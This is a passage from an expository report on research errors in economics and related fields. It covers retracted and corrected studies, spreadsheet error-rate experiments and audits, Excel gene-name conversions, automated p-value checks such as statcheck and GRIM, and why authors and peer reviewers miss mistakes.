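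The coding error did not affect the comparisons between states. Foote and Goetz challenged those on other grounds, showing that abortion and crime rates were already strongly correlated across states before 1985, when the first children born after legalisation were still too young to have affected crime. The journal printed the comment and the reply together in February 2008, seven years after the original paper. The exchange settled what the program had left out, but it did much less to settle whether abortion reduces crime.

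### Bad data in a program that runs correctly

Code can also run as intended on data that are wrong. Chen, Gangji and colleagues (2024), in *The Many Misspelling of Albuquerque*, re-examined a 2022 study of housing discrimination in American cities. The study included a separate control for each city, identified by name, but the names contained many misspellings and inconsistent capitalization. Statistics software treats "Albuquerque" and "albuquerque" as different cities, so one city could receive several controls. A race variable was also miscoded. Correcting either problem changed the size or statistical significance of several major results.

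The most prominent recent case of faulty data led to the retraction of *The economic commitment of climate change* (Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, 2024), which *Nature* published in April 2024. The paper estimated how temperature and rainfall affect economic growth in regions around the world, and projected that climate change would cost $38 trillion a year by 2049 and reduce income by 19% within 26 years. Readers opened it more than 300,000 times, according to Retraction Watch (2025).

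In August 2025 *Nature* published a critique by Thomas Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang. The study had projected a 62% reduction in world output by 2100, about three times as much as similar earlier studies, and they traced the difference to Uzbekistan. Fergana, a news agency that covers Central Asia, reported that the country's growth figures in the study swung wildly in several years, whereas World Bank data show fairly steady growth. Without Uzbekistan, the estimate was close to the earlier ones.

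Hsiang found it surprising that one small country could matter so much in such a large dataset. Part of the explanation is that a regression line is usually fitted by minimizing the sum of the squared distances between the line and the data. A growth figure 50 percentage points from the line adds as much to that sum as 100 figures that are each 5 points away. A few absurd values can therefore pull the line towards them, especially if the weather was unusual in the same years.

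A week later *Nature* published a second critique, by Christof Schötz, who worked at the same institute as the study's authors, the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK). Schötz argued that the study treated neighbouring regions as independent evidence, although their economies rise and fall together. This made the standard errors too small, as the duplicated rows did in the grant study. Schötz calculated that with corrected standard errors the results were not statistically significant.

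Kotz and colleagues accepted most of the criticism. The Daily Herald reported that they attributed the Uzbek figures to a problem in how the original data had been processed. They corrected the figures, changed how their model allowed for underlying economic trends, and got a reduction of 17% instead of 19%. Because they changed both the data and the method, the small difference between the two results doesn't show how much the data error mattered. The critics had changed only the data, by dropping Uzbekistan, and found a much larger difference in the projection for 2100. The revised study also has a wider range of uncertainty. Schötz was still not satisfied, because the revision allowed for links between nearby regions but ignored many links between distant ones in the same economic zone.

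*Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the study on 3 December 2025, less than 20 months after publication. PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) accepts full responsibility for the oversight and announces that the authors will submit a new version. In a separate statement, PIK relayed the authors' view that their broad conclusions still agree with other research, including that the damage from climate change exceeds the cost of limiting it. Those conclusions may be correct, but the support for them has to come from the other research until the new version of the retracted study passes review.

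The three journals did not respond simply according to how much of each result survived. *Nature* retracted a study whose authors say its central estimate barely changed, but the *American Economic Review* printed a comment on an article that had lost both of its main tests for causation. Looking only for retractions would miss most of the errors described here.

### How these papers came to be checked

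In each of the main cases, someone had a particular reason to check the work. A funder was relying on Moretti's article, Donohue and Levitt had made a startling claim about a sensitive subject, and the climate study's estimate for 2100 was far above earlier estimates. Most papers never attract this kind of attention, so these cases cannot be used to estimate how common coding errors are.

The selection could mislead in either direction. An error is one way to get a surprising result, so surprising papers may contain more errors than ordinary ones, but researchers may also check their own work more carefully when they expect it to be controversial. Published criticism is selected too, because a checker who finds nothing wrong has little to publish, and one who finds a serious error may give up before a journal accepts it. Wiebe's comment took about three years of work. *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*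 (Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer, 2023) studied the replications printed in the *American Economic Review*, and any such collection leaves out the checks that were never published. A better estimate of how often errors occur has to come from checking many papers, as *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola and Cook, 2024) did for the Institute for Replication's 110 articles.

Individual cases are better evidence of how an error arises and how long it can last. The omission in Donohue and Levitt's program went unreported for four years, and Moretti's sorting error remained in a public archive for years before a journal printed a correction. Anyone could have downloaded the files in both cases, but finding the error required reading the code line by line and comparing it with the article. These delays understate how long errors last, because they come only from errors that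 somebody eventually found.

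## Error counts from spreadsheet experiments, audits and automated scans

Researchers have counted errors in business spreadsheets since the 1980s, and more recently they have written programs that scan thousands of published genetics and psychology papers for errors. Hardly anyone has counted the errors in a broad sample of economists' spreadsheets.

### Spreadsheets with known answers

The usual measure of spreadsheet errors is the *cell error rate*, the share of cells that contain an error, often counting only formula cells. It is hard to measure in a working spreadsheet because nobody has a correct version to compare it with. Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii avoided this problem by having people build spreadsheets for word problems with known answers.

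In *Hitting the Wall*, Panko (1996) asked 72 business students to build a spreadsheet for a bid to build a wall. The wall is 20 feet long, 6 feet high and 2 feet thick, and can be made of brick at $2 per cubic foot or lava rock at $3. A crew of two works three eight-hour days at $10 an hour each. Fringe benefits add 20% to wages, and the bid adds a 30% profit margin to the total cost. The correct bids are $1,373 for brick and $1,685 for lava rock.

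Twenty-seven of the 72 students, or 38%, handed in a spreadsheet with an error. They made only 30 mistakes in all. A model solution needs 25 cells, or 1,800 across 72 spreadsheets, so the cell error rate was 1.7%. Eleven of the 30 mistakes came from forgetting that the crew had two members. That mistake alone lowers the brick bid to $998, which looks as reasonable as the correct figure. These students worked at home, but the error rate was similar among ten others who did the task in a laboratory, three of whom got it wrong.

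Harder tasks produce more errors. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, used spreadsheets from an experiment in which students forecast two years of income for a company that makes slow cookers. Forty-four of these spreadsheets contained 97 errors, an average of 2.2 each, compared with 0.4 for the wall task. The count is conservative because a mistake that appears in both years counts as one error.

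Panko (2000), in *Spreadsheet Errors*, compiled experiments by several research teams in which about a thousand people built 1,170 spreadsheets. Most had only 25 to 50 cells, but 51% of all the spreadsheets contained an error. In one comparison on the wall task, 24% of the spreadsheets by business students with at least 250 hours of practice were wrong, against 35% for those with little practice, and the cell error rates were 1.1% and 2.1%. Panko reports that the difference was not statistically significant and concludes that all groups make errors. But the experienced group had only 17 members, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit from practice. Working together seems to help more. In another experiment, the cell error rate was 4.6% for people working alone and 1.0% for groups of three.

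Across 14 experiments in which 967 people worked alone, the average cell error rate was 3.9%, according to Panko's *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016). The average combines very different tasks, and some of the experiments counted errors only in formula cells or in links between worksheets. In *Improving Methodology in Spreadsheet Error Research*, Panko acknowledges that the experiments have used only a few tasks and relied heavily on students. One of these tasks, the wall, is especially unrepresentative because Panko designed it to be easy.

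### Cells and lines of code

Most economists do their main analysis in code, so error rates in programming are more relevant to them. Panko cites four large collections of inspections at software companies, in which colleagues read a program line by line and found errors in 1.9%, 2.0%, 3.2% and 3.7% of lines. He argues that people make mistakes at similar rates in tasks of similar mental difficulty, such as writing a formula or a line of code.

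The match is approximate because a line of code can do more or less than a spreadsheet cell. Inspectors also overlook some errors, so the true rates for code are probably higher. At the observed rates, an economist who writes 3,000 lines would start with between 57 and 111 errors. The economist would soon notice many of them because they would stop the program or produce an absurd number.

Aurigemma and Panko report that software companies typically spend 30% to 40% of their development effort on testing and inspection, which reduces the error rate to about 0.1% or 0.2% of lines by the time the product ships. At that rate, 3,000 lines would still contain three to six errors, and an economist who does little testing should expect more.

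### The chance of at least one error

A low error rate per cell can still make an error somewhere in the spreadsheet very likely. Suppose each formula has a probability *e* of being wrong. It is then right with probability 1 − *e*. If mistakes in different formulas are independent, the probability that all *n* formulas are right is (1 − *e*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The probability of at least one error is what remains:

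P = 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

If each formula has a 1% chance of containing an error, independently of the others, a spreadsheet with 150 formulas has a 78% chance (1 − 0.99^150) of containing at least one. With 350 formulas, the chance is 97%.

| Formulas | *e* = 0.1% | *e* = 0.5% | *e* = 1% | *e* = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 50 | 5% | 22% | 39% | 64% |
| 150 | 14% | 53% | 78% | 95% |
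| 350 | 30% | 83% | 97% | 99.9% |

With the wall experiment's error rate of 1.7% per cell and 25 cells per spreadsheet, the formula implies that 34% of the spreadsheets should contain an error, and 38% did.

The chance of an error in a small spreadsheet is easy to exaggerate. Panko wrote in 1996 that an error rate of 1% makes an error nearly certain over ten or twenty cells, but the chance works out to 10% for ten cells and 18% for twenty. The table in Panko's *Thinking is Bad* (2008) has the right figure for ten formulas and shows that an error becomes likely only with many more.

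This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose half of all spreadsheet authors make no mistakes and the other half get 2% of their formulas wrong. The average error rate is still 1%, but the share of 150-formula spreadsheets with an error is half of 95%, or about 48%, instead of 78%. Errors that cluster in the work of a few people, or in one badly understood part of a calculation, leave more spreadsheets free of errors than independent errors would at the same average rate.

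A spreadsheet author usually writes a formula once and copies it down a column, so an error in the original is repeated in every copy. Suppose 350 formula cells are copies of 35 originals, each with a 1% chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one error is then 1 − 0.99^35, or about 30%, compared with 97% if all 350 had been written separately. Panko therefore sets *n* to the number of formulas written from scratch. Copying can also introduce new errors, for example when a reference shifts to the wrong row, so the true probability is somewhat higher than this calculation suggests.

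The formula gives the chance of an error somewhere in the spreadsheet. For the chance that a particular result is wrong, *n* should include only the formulas used to calculate it. Reinhart and Rogoff's range left out five countries, but only Belgium's absence changed the growth figure for the highest debt group.

### Audits of spreadsheets in use

In *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models*, Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008) examined 50 finished spreadsheets that had been in use for some time. The spreadsheets came from consulting companies, a bank, a college, a state agency, an energy company and the web. The auditors were students and recent graduates with several years' experience of Excel and about ten hours of training in the method. They ran two auditing programs, studied a map of each worksheet that showed where a run of copied formulas broke off, and then read the formulas they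 had not yet checked. An audit took 3.25 hours on average.

Researchers who audited 50 spreadsheets found errors in 47 of them. Of the 270,722 formula cells, 4,855 were wrong, a rate of 1.79%. These came from 483 separate mistakes, which affected an average of ten cells each. One spreadsheet had 1,711 of the wrong cells, more than a third of the total.

The rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. The auditors included formulas with a number typed into them, such as =B2\*1.2, where the 1.2 should have been in a cell of its own. Such a formula can be correct now but may become wrong if someone later updates the figure elsewhere and forgets the formula. These formulas account for 2,111 of the 4,855 error cells, and the rate falls to 1.0% without them.

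Even the higher figure is much lower than the 3.9% from the experiments, but the two rates measure different things. Panko counts a copied mistake once, and the small laboratory spreadsheets contain few copies. The median spreadsheet in the audit had 1,294 formulas, of which only 105 or 193 were originals rather than copies, depending on which program counted them. Spreadsheets with any mistakes had a median of seven separate ones, which is 3.6% of 193 or 6.7% of 105. These percentages are rough, because they divide one median by another and include the typed-in numbers, but they suggest that people who build spreadsheets at work make mistakes about as often as people in experiments do.

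### How much the errors changed

The auditors in that study could not ask the spreadsheets' developers what a formula was supposed to do. Powell, Lawson and Baker (2008), in *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, describe a further audit in which the developers were available to answer questions. Five volunteers from each of five organisations supplied one spreadsheet each. Two researchers independently audited each spreadsheet, then discussed every suspicious cell with the developer. They corrected the confirmed errors and recorded how much the most important affected figure changed.

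| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspicious cells or groups of cells | 381 |
| Not an error, or only poor practice | 264 |
| Confirmed errors | 117 |
| – no effect on any figure | 47 |
| – effect below 10% | 47 |
| – effect of 10% or more | 19 |
| – percentage undefined because the original figure was zero | 4 |

Many errors had no effect because the formula pointed to a wrong cell that happened to contain the same value as the right one. Among the others, four changed a figure by more than 100%, and the largest error in money terms exceeded $100 million. Nine of the 25 spreadsheets had no confirmed errors, including all five from a small consulting company. Two spreadsheets from another organisation accounted for 66 of the 117 errors.

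Developers confirmed fewer than a third of the auditors' suspicions. They knew what their formulas meant, which an outsider often doesn't, but they also had a reason to play down their own mistakes. Some told the researchers they had knowingly left a formula slightly wrong because the answer was close enough. The researchers had also asked the volunteers to choose spreadsheets they understood well, so the sample may be better than average.

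Powell and colleagues suggest that developers look hardest for errors in the figures they care about, so the errors that remain tend to be in places that matter less. If economists do the same, errors should be rarer in a paper's main table than in its appendix. Authors will still tend to overlook an error that produces the result they expected.

### The dispute over earlier rates

Before these audits, writers on spreadsheets often repeated two figures from Panko's review of field studies: 94% of spreadsheets and 5.2% of cells contain errors. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, traced both figures to their sources and found them unreliable.

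Their most damaging point concerns the second figure, an average of 5.2% across 43 spreadsheets. Thirty of these were project-finance models audited by the consultancy Mercer, with a reported rate of 6.9%. That rate was the share of original formulas that auditors had questioned in the first version of a model, and the models went through six more revisions on average before completion. Nobody had established how many of the questions concerned real errors. Without the Mercer models, the average falls to about 1.3%. Panko seems to have accepted this, since the table in the 2016 paper lists the Mercer models without a cell error rate.

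The 94% combines studies that counted different things. According to Panko, the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand counted spreadsheets that were off by at least 5%, KPMG counted those with "major errors", and both arrived at 91%. Britain's tax authority had earlier counted only errors that led to a demand for more tax, and found them in 11% of 273 spreadsheets. Definitions this different could produce rates of 11% and 91% even for equally good spreadsheets.

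Another problem is that few of the studies describe how their spreadsheets were chosen. A company may pay for an audit because a spreadsheet is important, in which case the people who built it may have taken unusual care, and the measured error rate would be too low. It may also pay for one because someone already suspects that the spreadsheet is wrong, which would make the rate too high.

Powell and colleagues also warn against applying laboratory error rates to real work. A typist may hit the wrong key 5% to 10% of the time, yet far less than 1% of the characters in a finished document are wrong. Similarly, people have a chance to notice mistakes in a company spreadsheet because they use it repeatedly, whereas a laboratory spreadsheet is small and nobody uses it again. This objection is weaker for research, because an economist may use a spreadsheet for one paper and never open it again,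 leaving far fewer chances to correct it than a monthly budget gets.

Panko, by contrast, argues that most field audits are too superficial, with a single inspector who gets no proper explanation of the spreadsheet beforehand, and that researchers rarely test how many errors their method misses. Aurigemma and Panko report that commercial inspections use teams of three to five people, each spending about 50 hours. An auditor working alone for 3.25 hours will presumably miss many errors, so the 1.79% figure may be too low.

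Neither side has produced an error rate precise enough to quote to a decimal place. Powell and colleagues say the average cannot yet be estimated accurately, though they agree with Panko that errors are common. Serious errors are much rarer. Panko (2008), in *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors*, puts the share of spreadsheets with "show stopper" errors at about 5%, a figure that appears to come from interviews with professional auditors. For economics, the field audits make it unlikely that a large spreadsheet is entirely correct, but they give little reason to assume that its main result is wrong.

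### Gene names that Excel turned into dates

An automated scan avoids the disagreement over what counts as an error by looking for one kind that is easy to recognise. Geneticists publish long lists of genes in Excel files, and some genes have names that look like dates. Excel changes *SEPT2* to 2-Sep and *MARCH1* to 1-Mar as soon as someone types the name or opens a text file that contains it. It also reads the identifier 2310009E13 as a number in scientific notation, 2.31E+13, and it doesn't warn the user about either kind of change.

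Researchers first reported in 2004 that Excel was converting some gene names to dates and numbers. For *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (2016), Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta wrote a program to find these errors. They downloaded 35,175 Excel files that accompanied papers published in 18 journals between 2005 and 2015, and found gene lists in the files of 3,597 papers. The program searched these lists for dates and converted numbers, and the researchers opened every suspicious file to check. They confirmed errors in 704 of these papers (19.6%). The journal that published the 2004 warning had errors in 13.8% of its papers with gene lists.

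The publicity did not reduce the problem. In *Gene name errors*, Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021) scanned open-access genetics papers from 2014 to 2020 and found errors in 3,436 of the 11,117 with gene lists, or 30.9%. The share was 30.1% in 2014 and 31.4% in 2020. The overall share exceeds the earlier 19.6% partly because the sample included many more journals and the new program recognised another form of the error. Excel converts *SEPT2* typed in 2021 to 2 September 2021 and stores it as 44441, the number of days counted from the start of 1900. If the user then changes the column's format to plain numbers, the cell shows only 44441.

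The committee that names human genes eventually changed the vulnerable names, turning *SEPT1* into *SEPTIN1* and *MARCH1* into *MARCHF1*. Many other species still have genes with such names, and versions of Excel in other languages recognise other month names. Abeysooriya and colleagues found *AGO2* converted to 2 August, probably by a copy of Excel set to Italian, Spanish or Portuguese. Old names also persist in existing files. The developers of *Gene Updater*, a tool that repairs converted names, examined files that 11 journals had published in June 2022 and found that 28 of the 81 with gene names still contained dates. In 2023 Microsoft added a setting that lets users turn the conversion off.

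These scans are more precise than the spreadsheet audits. In the 2021 study, only 34 of 3,470 flagged papers were false alarms, so the program's precision was 99%. Its recall, the share of real errors it finds, is unknown. It would miss errors in a row of gene names, for example, because it searches only vertical lists.

Most of the errors probably did little harm. In the 2016 study, a reader could work out the original name from other information in all but 166 of the 987 affected files. But the scans are unusually good evidence that silent errors can survive into published files. Anyone who sorted the column could see the error, and researchers had known about it for years, yet authors, referees and editors let it through in roughly a fifth to a third of the papers where it could occur. The same conversion can affect product, industry and region codes in economists' files if they look like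 dates.

### Statistics that contradict themselves

Readers can spot some errors without any data because two numbers in a paper contradict each other. In Powell and colleagues' audit, the largest spreadsheet has 63,371 formulas according to the text but 63,731 according to a table, because someone swapped two digits. A program called statcheck searches psychology papers for a similar kind of contradiction.

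Psychologists usually report a statistical test in a fixed format, such as *t*(15) = 2.30, *p* = .036. Here 2.30 is the test statistic, which measures how far the result is from zero relative to chance variation, and 15 is the number of degrees of freedom, which depends on the sample size. The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if there were no true effect. The test statistic and degrees of freedom determine the *p*-value, so statcheck can recalculate it and compare it with the printed one.

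Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran the program on articles from eight major journals. They started with 30,717 articles, according to *Multibridge*, a later paper on statistical methods, and the program found readable results in just over half. Of the articles with readable results, 49.6% contained at least one *p*-value that did not match its test, and 12.9% had a mismatch that might change the conclusion, such as a printed value below .05 and a recalculated one above it. Among individual *p*-values, 9.7% were mismatched and 1.4% had a mismatch of the more serious kind, according to *Research practices and statistical reporting quality in 250 economic psychology master's theses*.

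The formula for spreadsheets helps relate the error rate per *p*-value to the share of articles with an error. The sample had more than 250,000 *p*-values, or roughly 15 per article. If each had an independent 9.7% chance of being wrong, 78% of articles would contain an error. The actual share was about half, partly because some articles report only a few tests and probably also because errors cluster in the work of less careful authors.

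Error rates also vary between fields and journals. *Statistical Reporting Errors and Collaboration on Statistical Analyses in Psychological Science* found at least one error in 63% of articles overall, but only 24% of those from the *Journal of Applied Psychology*.

Serious mismatches were more common among results that authors had reported as significant than among those reported as not significant. This difference would be hard to explain if authors made and corrected mistakes regardless of the outcome. Authors may check disappointing results more carefully than welcome ones. Journals also prefer significant results, so a mistake that produces one may be more likely to be published. Some authors may also have misreported deliberately. The scan cannot distinguish between these explanations, but all of them would apply in economics too.

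### False alarms

Some mismatches are not errors, and the simplest cause of these is rounding. *Willingness to Share Research Data*, which also recalculated *p*-values, gives the example of an article that reports *t*(15) = 2.3 and *p* = .034. The recalculated *p*-value is .036. But the 2.3 may be rounded from any value between 2.25 and 2.35, so the *p*-value could be anywhere from .033 to .040, and the printed result is acceptable.

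Other false alarms come from legitimate choices of method. A one-sided test, which looks for an effect in only one direction, halves the *p*-value. An author who reports *t*(28) = 1.80 and *p* = .041 from such a test is correct, but a program that assumes a two-sided test calculates .083 and flags a serious error. Authors who run many tests may multiply their *p*-values to allow for the greater risk of a chance finding, and this also produces a mismatch.

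The dispute became public in 2016, when one of Nuijten's co-authors, Chris Hartgerink, posted automatic reports on about 50,000 psychology papers on the discussion site PubPeer. The German Psychological Society objected that false alarms could damage authors' reputations, which was a reasonable complaint because nobody had checked the reports by hand before they were published. False alarms are less of a problem for the overall counts, although one-sided tests could explain part of the excess of serious mismatches among significant results. Multiplied *p*-values could not explain it, because they make a result look weaker.

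Even a real mismatch between printed and recalculated *p*-values may leave the conclusion intact. *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental philosophy* found at least one mismatch in 67 of 173 papers, after excluding a further paper in which all 15 tests were mismatched. One of those 15 tests had a statistic of 9.8 with 120 degrees of freedom and a printed *p*-value of .002, but the recalculated value was 1. With one degree of freedom, a statistic of 9.8 gives .002. The excluded paper probably reported some other number, perhaps the sample size, as the degrees of freedom, so the printed *p*-value may have been correct.

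### An impossible mean

Another test, GRIM, needs only a mean and a sample size. Nicholas Brown and James Heathers proposed it in 2016 for whole-number data, such as answers on a scale from 1 to 7. The sum of whole numbers is a whole number, so the mean must be a whole number divided by the sample size.

Suppose a paper reports that 30 firms won an average of 2.35 training grants. Thirty times 2.35 is 70.5, and the nearest whole-number totals, 70 and 71, give means of 2.33 and 2.37. No set of 30 whole numbers has a mean that rounds to 2.35, so either the mean or the sample size is wrong, or the paper has left out something, such as a firm that did not answer.

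With whole-number data from 30 firms, a mean can have only 30 of the 100 possible two-decimal endings, so a random mistake in the decimals would fail the GRIM test about 70% of the time. With 100 firms or more, every ending is possible and the test can't detect mistakes. GRIM is therefore useful for small laboratory experiments, including those in economics, but not for a payroll file with thousands of firms. It doesn't work for average wages either, since wages are seldom whole numbers.

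### Applying such scans to economics

Statcheck can extract little from most economics papers, because economists usually print coefficients and standard errors in tables and mark significant results with stars. A similar program could divide each coefficient by its standard error and compare the ratio with the stars. In the grant study, for example, a star beside the coefficient of $15 would be a mistake, because its standard error is $10.

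Rounding limits this check more severely than it does in psychology. If a table prints a coefficient of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.01, the unrounded coefficient could be anywhere from 0.015 to 0.025, and the unrounded standard error anywhere from 0.005 to 0.015. Their ratio could then be anywhere from 1 to 5, which is too wide a range for the program to check whether the significance star is right.

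Such a program would find numbers copied wrongly or marked with the wrong significance stars. It could not have found Moretti's sorting mistake, because a coefficient and standard error calculated from the same wrong rows are consistent with each other. To count errors of that kind, people have to read and re-run the authors' code, as the Institute for Replication's teams did.

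## Why authors, referees and readers miss errors

Authors have the best chance of catching an error, because they have all the files and know what they meant each line to do. But they usually have no correct answer to check against. Someone who writes a program to open customer accounts can enter a test customer and see whether the account appears with the right name. An economist who estimates the effect of training grants on wages can't check the result this way, because nobody knows the true effect.

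Software testers call a source of correct answers an *oracle*. Panko (2007) writes in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* that the lack of an oracle is probably the most serious obstacle to testing a spreadsheet with different inputs. Economists could redo the calculation another way, but that takes time and the second version may contain errors too. They can also invent data with a known effect, say $15 a week, and see whether their program recovers it. This tests the regression, but it won't reveal a bad merge unless the invented files contain the same kind of duplicates as the real ones.

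Panko adds that people tend to pick test values likely to confirm that their work is right. In the grant study, an economist who tested the merge on three firms with one grant each would see it work correctly.

### Looking for errors line by line

Researchers have tested how well people find errors by reading every formula or line of code, using spreadsheets and programs with known errors. Panko reports that people found 60% of the errors on average across nine spreadsheet experiments with more than 1,000 participants.

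Some errors are much harder to find than others. Aurigemma and Panko describe an experiment by Warren Anderson in which 65 people with an average of almost seven years of spreadsheet experience looked for 15 planted errors. A formula whose range stopped short, the kind of mistake made in the debt spreadsheet, was found by 52% of them, and a faulty lookup formula by only 6%.

Professionals correct more spreadsheet errors than students, but they still miss many. Bishop and McDaid (2008), in *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, planted 42 errors in a spreadsheet of a small company's payroll and expenses. Thirteen professionals, mostly accountants, corrected 72% of them, and 34 accounting and finance students corrected 58%. One formula referred to the wrong cell on another worksheet. Five of the professionals fixed it, six noticed a problem but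 replaced the formula with another wrong one, and two missed it.

Groups find more errors than individuals. The table compares three experiments, including Johnson and Tjahjono's study of program code, which Panko cites. The last column shows what three people would find between them if every error were equally hard to spot and each person had an independent chance of spotting it.

| Experiment | Material | One person | Three people | Three people, if independent |
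|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panko, students | Spreadsheet | 63% | 83% | 95% |
| Bishop and McDaid, students | Spreadsheet | 58% | 81% | 93% |
| Johnson and Tjahjono | Program code | 23% | 44% | 54% |

Bishop and McDaid's students worked alone, and the figure for three people comes from pooling the results of every possible trio. In all three experiments, the groups' detection rates are below those in the last column, probably because some errors are hard for everyone to find. A third or fourth co-author checking for errors therefore helps less than one would expect from the individual rates.

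The low detection rates for code matter most for economics. Panko reports that a single inspector typically finds 20% to 40% of the errors in a program, and that inspectors do best at about 100 lines an hour, in sessions of no more than about an hour. At that pace, each inspector would need 30 sessions to read a 3,000-line program. Software companies also begin an inspection by explaining to the whole team what each part of the program is for. A co-author who opens an unfamiliar file the night before submission has no such introduction and too little time to read at the recommended pace.

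In most of these experiments, people inspected someone else's work. Authors checking their own work know it better, but they may also repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error. Aurigemma and Panko distinguish planning errors, where the person intended the wrong calculation, from execution errors, where the person intended the right one but entered it wrongly. Students who inspected other students' spreadsheets found 69% of the execution errors but only 48% of the planning errors, which were far more common. An author who wrongly believes that a many-to-many merge is the right command can reread the code many times without noticing the error.

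Older checking software did little to help find errors. Aurigemma and Panko had five students run Excel's error checker and a commercial program on the same student spreadsheets, which gave 970 chances to flag an error. The students already knew where the errors were and could count any flag that might have been slightly useful, but they recorded only five.

### Confidence without feedback

Authors might search harder if they knew how likely they were to have made a mistake. Panko (2008), in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, asked 80 students to build an income forecast and then estimate the chance that it contained an error. The 35 who worked alone estimated 18% on average, but 86% of them had made an error. The students who worked in groups of three estimated 13%, and 27% of the groups had made an error. The groups were no less confident than the individuals, and their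 estimates were closer to the truth mainly because they made fewer errors.

Experienced people are overconfident too. Panko cites an experiment in which nine highly experienced spreadsheet developers built three spreadsheets each. Every developer made at least one error, yet on average they described themselves as "quite confident" in the results.

Panko argues that people need regular feedback to judge their own accuracy. Expert bridge players, who see how each hand turns out and study it afterwards, judge their chances well. Blackjack dealers see just as many hands but have no reason to analyse them, and they judge no better than anyone else. Authors notice the errors they correct, which can make them think they are good at catching errors, but they never learn how many they missed. Few economists get any further feedback, because hardly anyone checks their code after publication.

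In a second experiment, Panko warned some students beforehand by telling them what share of earlier students had got the task wrong. He described the effect on their confidence and accuracy as modest.

### Checking the results that surprise

Authors check unexpected results more carefully than expected ones, which give them less reason to look for mistakes. *Error detection bias in research*, a forum post by a researcher who analyses data, describes a familiar sequence in which a program produces something unexpected and the researcher goes back through the code, sometimes finding a mistake.

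The statistician Andrew Gelman had to publish a correction stating that everything in the crucial section of a paper of his should be considered wrong until proved otherwise. He told Nuzzo (2015), in *Fooling Ourselves*, that coding errors often produce ridiculous results, which send the researcher back to the code, but that the results in his paper had "seemed perfectly reasonable".

An invented example shows how this habit affects which errors remain. Suppose economists run 1,000 analyses and 250 contain a bug. Half of the bugs push the result towards what the author expected, and half push it away. Authors recheck 10% of the welcome results and 80% of the unwelcome ones, and rechecking finds 70% of the bugs in those results.

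| | Bug gives a welcome result | Bug gives an unwelcome result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyses with a bug | 125 | 125 | 250 |
| Rechecked | 12.5 | 100 | 112.5 |
| Bug found | 8.75 | 70 | 78.75 |
| **Bug survives** | **116.25** | **55** | **171.25** |

About 171 bugs survive, and 68% of them favour the author's expectation, although the original bugs favoured neither direction. If the authors had rechecked 45% of both kinds of result, they would have done the same amount of work and left the same number of bugs, but only half would have favoured the expectation. In this example, selective checking changes which errors remain, not how many, so they no longer cancel out when someone averages the results of many papers.

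The size of the effect depends on the assumptions. If authors rechecked 40% of welcome results and 60% of unwelcome ones, 55% of the surviving bugs would favour the expectation. The 70% detection rate is also generous for one person reading code. At 30%, about 216 bugs would survive and 56% of them would favour the expectation, because rechecking would remove fewer bugs of either kind. The example assumes that each bug decides whether the result is welcome. Many real bugs are too small to do that, so the author has no reason to suspect them, whichever way they move the result.

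Rechecking a surprising result is sensible, because an error may have caused it, but rechecking only surprising results introduces bias. Some physicists avoid this bias by having the program add an unknown random number to the estimate until they have finished the code, so they cannot tell whether the result is the one they hoped for.

Indirect evidence suggests that economists have reason to check their work selectively. In *The Null Result Penalty*, Chopra found that economists considered a study less publishable, less important and lower in quality if it found no significant effect, even when its estimates were equally precise. PhD students and journal editors marked such studies down by similar amounts. An author who gets a null result therefore has a reason to hope that a bug caused it. Selective checking could explain the excess of serious mismatches among significant results in psychology,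 but there are other possible explanations.

Evidence is missing on how often economists recheck expected results compared with surprising ones. An experiment could give many programmers code containing the same mistake and randomly vary whether it produces an expected answer. That would show whether surprise helps people find the mistake, but not how they behave after two years of work on their own paper, with a publication at stake. Records of published errors can't settle the question either, because they omit the errors nobody noticed.

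### What referees can see

Hamermesh (2007), in *Replication in Economics*, points out that referees can check a theorist's proofs, but that none "can or will re-estimate the models" in an empirical paper. The editor has to rely on the author's reputation and on whether the results seem believable, and wrong results can seem believable too.

Referees also miss many of the problems that are visible in the manuscript. The best evidence comes from the medical journal *BMJ*, which has sent its reviewers papers with planted errors. In a trial published in 1998, Godlee et al. added eight weaknesses to a paper the journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two of the eight. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference to this number.

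Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) ran a larger trial to test whether training would help. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, they sent 607 reviewers three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. The training, given after the first paper, had only a small effect. ASAPbio, a group that promotes changes in scientific publishing, notes that the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies of training for reviewers and concluded that it may slightly improve how well they detect errors.

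The reviewers of the first paper found 29% of the major errors. Two reviewers working independently would catch about half if all errors were equally hard to find. They would probably catch fewer, because some errors were much easier to spot than others. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection noticed that the method of assigning patients to treatments was biased, compared with less than 40% of the other reviewers.

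These were medical reviewers. Economics referees may do better, because they often write longer reports and review a paper through several rounds of revision. But the planted errors were flaws of method that a careful reader could find in the text. A referee who has only the manuscript cannot find a badly sorted file, and can at best notice a symptom, such as the inconsistent elasticities in Moretti's article.

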